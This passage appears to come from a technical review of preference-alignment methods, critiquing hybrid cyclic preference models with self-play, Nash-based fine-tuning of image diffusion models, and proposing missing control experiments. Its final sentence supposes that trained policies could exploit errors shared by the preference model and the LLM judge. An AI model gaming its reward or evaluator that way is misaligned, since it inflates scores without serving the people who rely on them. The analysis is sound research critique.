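| −1 | 0 and 2 | 0.42 and 1.58 | 38.66 |
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 40.62 |
| 1 | 2 and 0 | 1.58 and 0.42 | 41.90 |
| 2 | 3 and −1 | 2.15 and −0.15 | 40.15 |

At $\lambda = 2$, the cyclic part had a negative weight in every round, so training worked against it, and the win rate was only about half a point lower than when both parts had full weight. If the cyclic part carried valuable information about human preferences, reversing it should have hurt more. (The scalar part also counted for more, which may have hidden some of the damage.)

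At $\lambda = -2$, training worked against the scalar reward in all three rounds, but the policy finished 4.1 points above the starting model. A purely cyclic score could hardly produce that gain, because it doesn't favor better responses overall. The vectors must have learned an ordinary ranking too, which fits the finding that they don't average to zero. A hybrid model's advantage over a scalar reward may therefore come from having two ways to learn the same kind of ranking.

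The differences between neighbouring settings are within the likely error, and the reported figures appear to come from one training run each. Huang and colleagues checked the judge, GPT-4o mini. A human annotator agreed with it on 442 of 500 pairs, and two other GPT models ranked the main methods in the same order. The order therefore does not depend on one judge, but these checks used the same answers, so they cannot show whether a second training run would give the same result.

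The gains carried over to a stronger starting model. Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned using preference models trained from Gemma 2B, reached 52.2% with the hybrid model and dynamic SPPO, against 48.8% with the Bradley-Terry reward and ordinary SPPO. Both the preference model and the schedule changed, so the 3.4-point gain can't be attributed to either one alone.

### Nash training of image generators

*Towards General Preference Alignment* argues that preference cycles justify Nash-based fine-tuning of diffusion models, and reports that its method beats existing ones at generating images from text. The researchers fine-tuned two public image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL. For each prompt, the current model generates eight images, and five automatic scorers rank them by qualities such as attractiveness and how well they match the prompt. The images with the best and worst average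 ranks become the preferred and rejected examples.

Averaging ranks removes any cycle before training starts. If three scorers ranked three images as Anna, Ben and Carla rank their responses, each image would have an average rank of two, and the three would be tied in training. The average rank is a Borda count, which puts the eight images in a single order, so a scalar reward could supply the same kind of signal.

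The loss has the same limitation. For a preferred image $x^+$ and a rejected image $x^-$, it is

$$-\log \sigma\big(f(x^+) - f(x^-)\big), \qquad f(x) = \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)^{\gamma}\, p_{\mathrm{prev}}(x)^{1-\gamma}},$$

where $p_\theta$ is the model in training, $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the original model, $p_{\mathrm{prev}}$ the model from the previous step, and $\gamma$ a number between 0 and 1. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with $f$ as the reward. The derivation begins with the Nash objective, but its exact update needs each image's win rate against the current model, and the researchers substitute the logistic loss because those win rates are hard to compute.

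When $\gamma = 1$, the method is DPO on fresh samples, the paper's main baseline, so the experiment isolates the effect of including the previous model. Averaged over the five scorers, images from models fine-tuned with the baseline beat the original model's 71% to 76% of the time, compared with 73% to 79% for the new method. The gain was 1.5 to 5.0 points across two generators and three sets of prompts. Values of $\gamma$ near one half worked best on most scorers.

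A weaker penalty could explain this gain. If the preference signal stayed the same from step to step, training would settle where $p_\theta$ equals $p_{\mathrm{prev}}$. At that point, the policy would have moved away from the original model as if the penalty weight were $\gamma$ times as large, so $\gamma = \tfrac12$ effectively halves the penalty. The natural control would be the baseline with half the penalty. The evaluation also uses the same five scorers that produced the training pairs, so it is better evidence of how well the method optimizes its training signal than of what people would prefer.

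Fresh samples alone don't guarantee an improvement. When the researchers trained SDXL only on its own preferred images, the resulting images lost to the original model's more often than they won. They suggest that the training images were of low quality because the model generated them in only ten steps, and that methods that also use the rejected images can learn from the contrast.

### The runs that are missing

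The main missing experiment is reward maximization with a cyclic preference model. Without it, researchers can't tell whether the hybrid model helped because self-play could respond to its cycles or because it ranked responses better.

A simple experiment with the log-odds version of self-play could fill this gap. Researchers would draw new responses from the current model in every round, as usual. In one run, they would score these responses against each other, and in a second run, against a stored set of responses from the starting model. The second run maximizes a fixed reward, which is each response's average log-odds against the stored set. With a Bradley-Terry preference model, the two runs would have the same target because the choice of opponents cancels out. With a cyclic model, any systematic difference between the runs would have to come from the part of the model's scores that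 no scalar reward can reproduce.

That part can be large without forming a cycle, so researchers would also need to know which prompts the gains come from, which averages over all prompts don't show. If cycles matter, the gains should be concentrated on prompts where the preference model predicts that none of the sampled responses beats all the others.

The usual benchmarks are also a poor test of the Nash policy's guarantee. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare a model with one fixed opponent, but the guarantee concerns the policy's worst opponent. In the 80/60/60 cycle, if the benchmark's reference model always gives A, a policy that always gives C wins 60% of the time and the Nash policy wins 50%. The benchmark would rank the Nash policy lower, even though the policy that always gives C loses 60% of the time to one that always gives B. Matching the trained policies against each other, and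 against new policies trained to beat them, would test the guarantee.

None of the four cells has yet been tested with equal-length answers, repeated training runs and human judges together. Human votes would matter most on prompts with predicted cycles, where the trained policies could be exploiting errors that the preference model and the LLM judge share.
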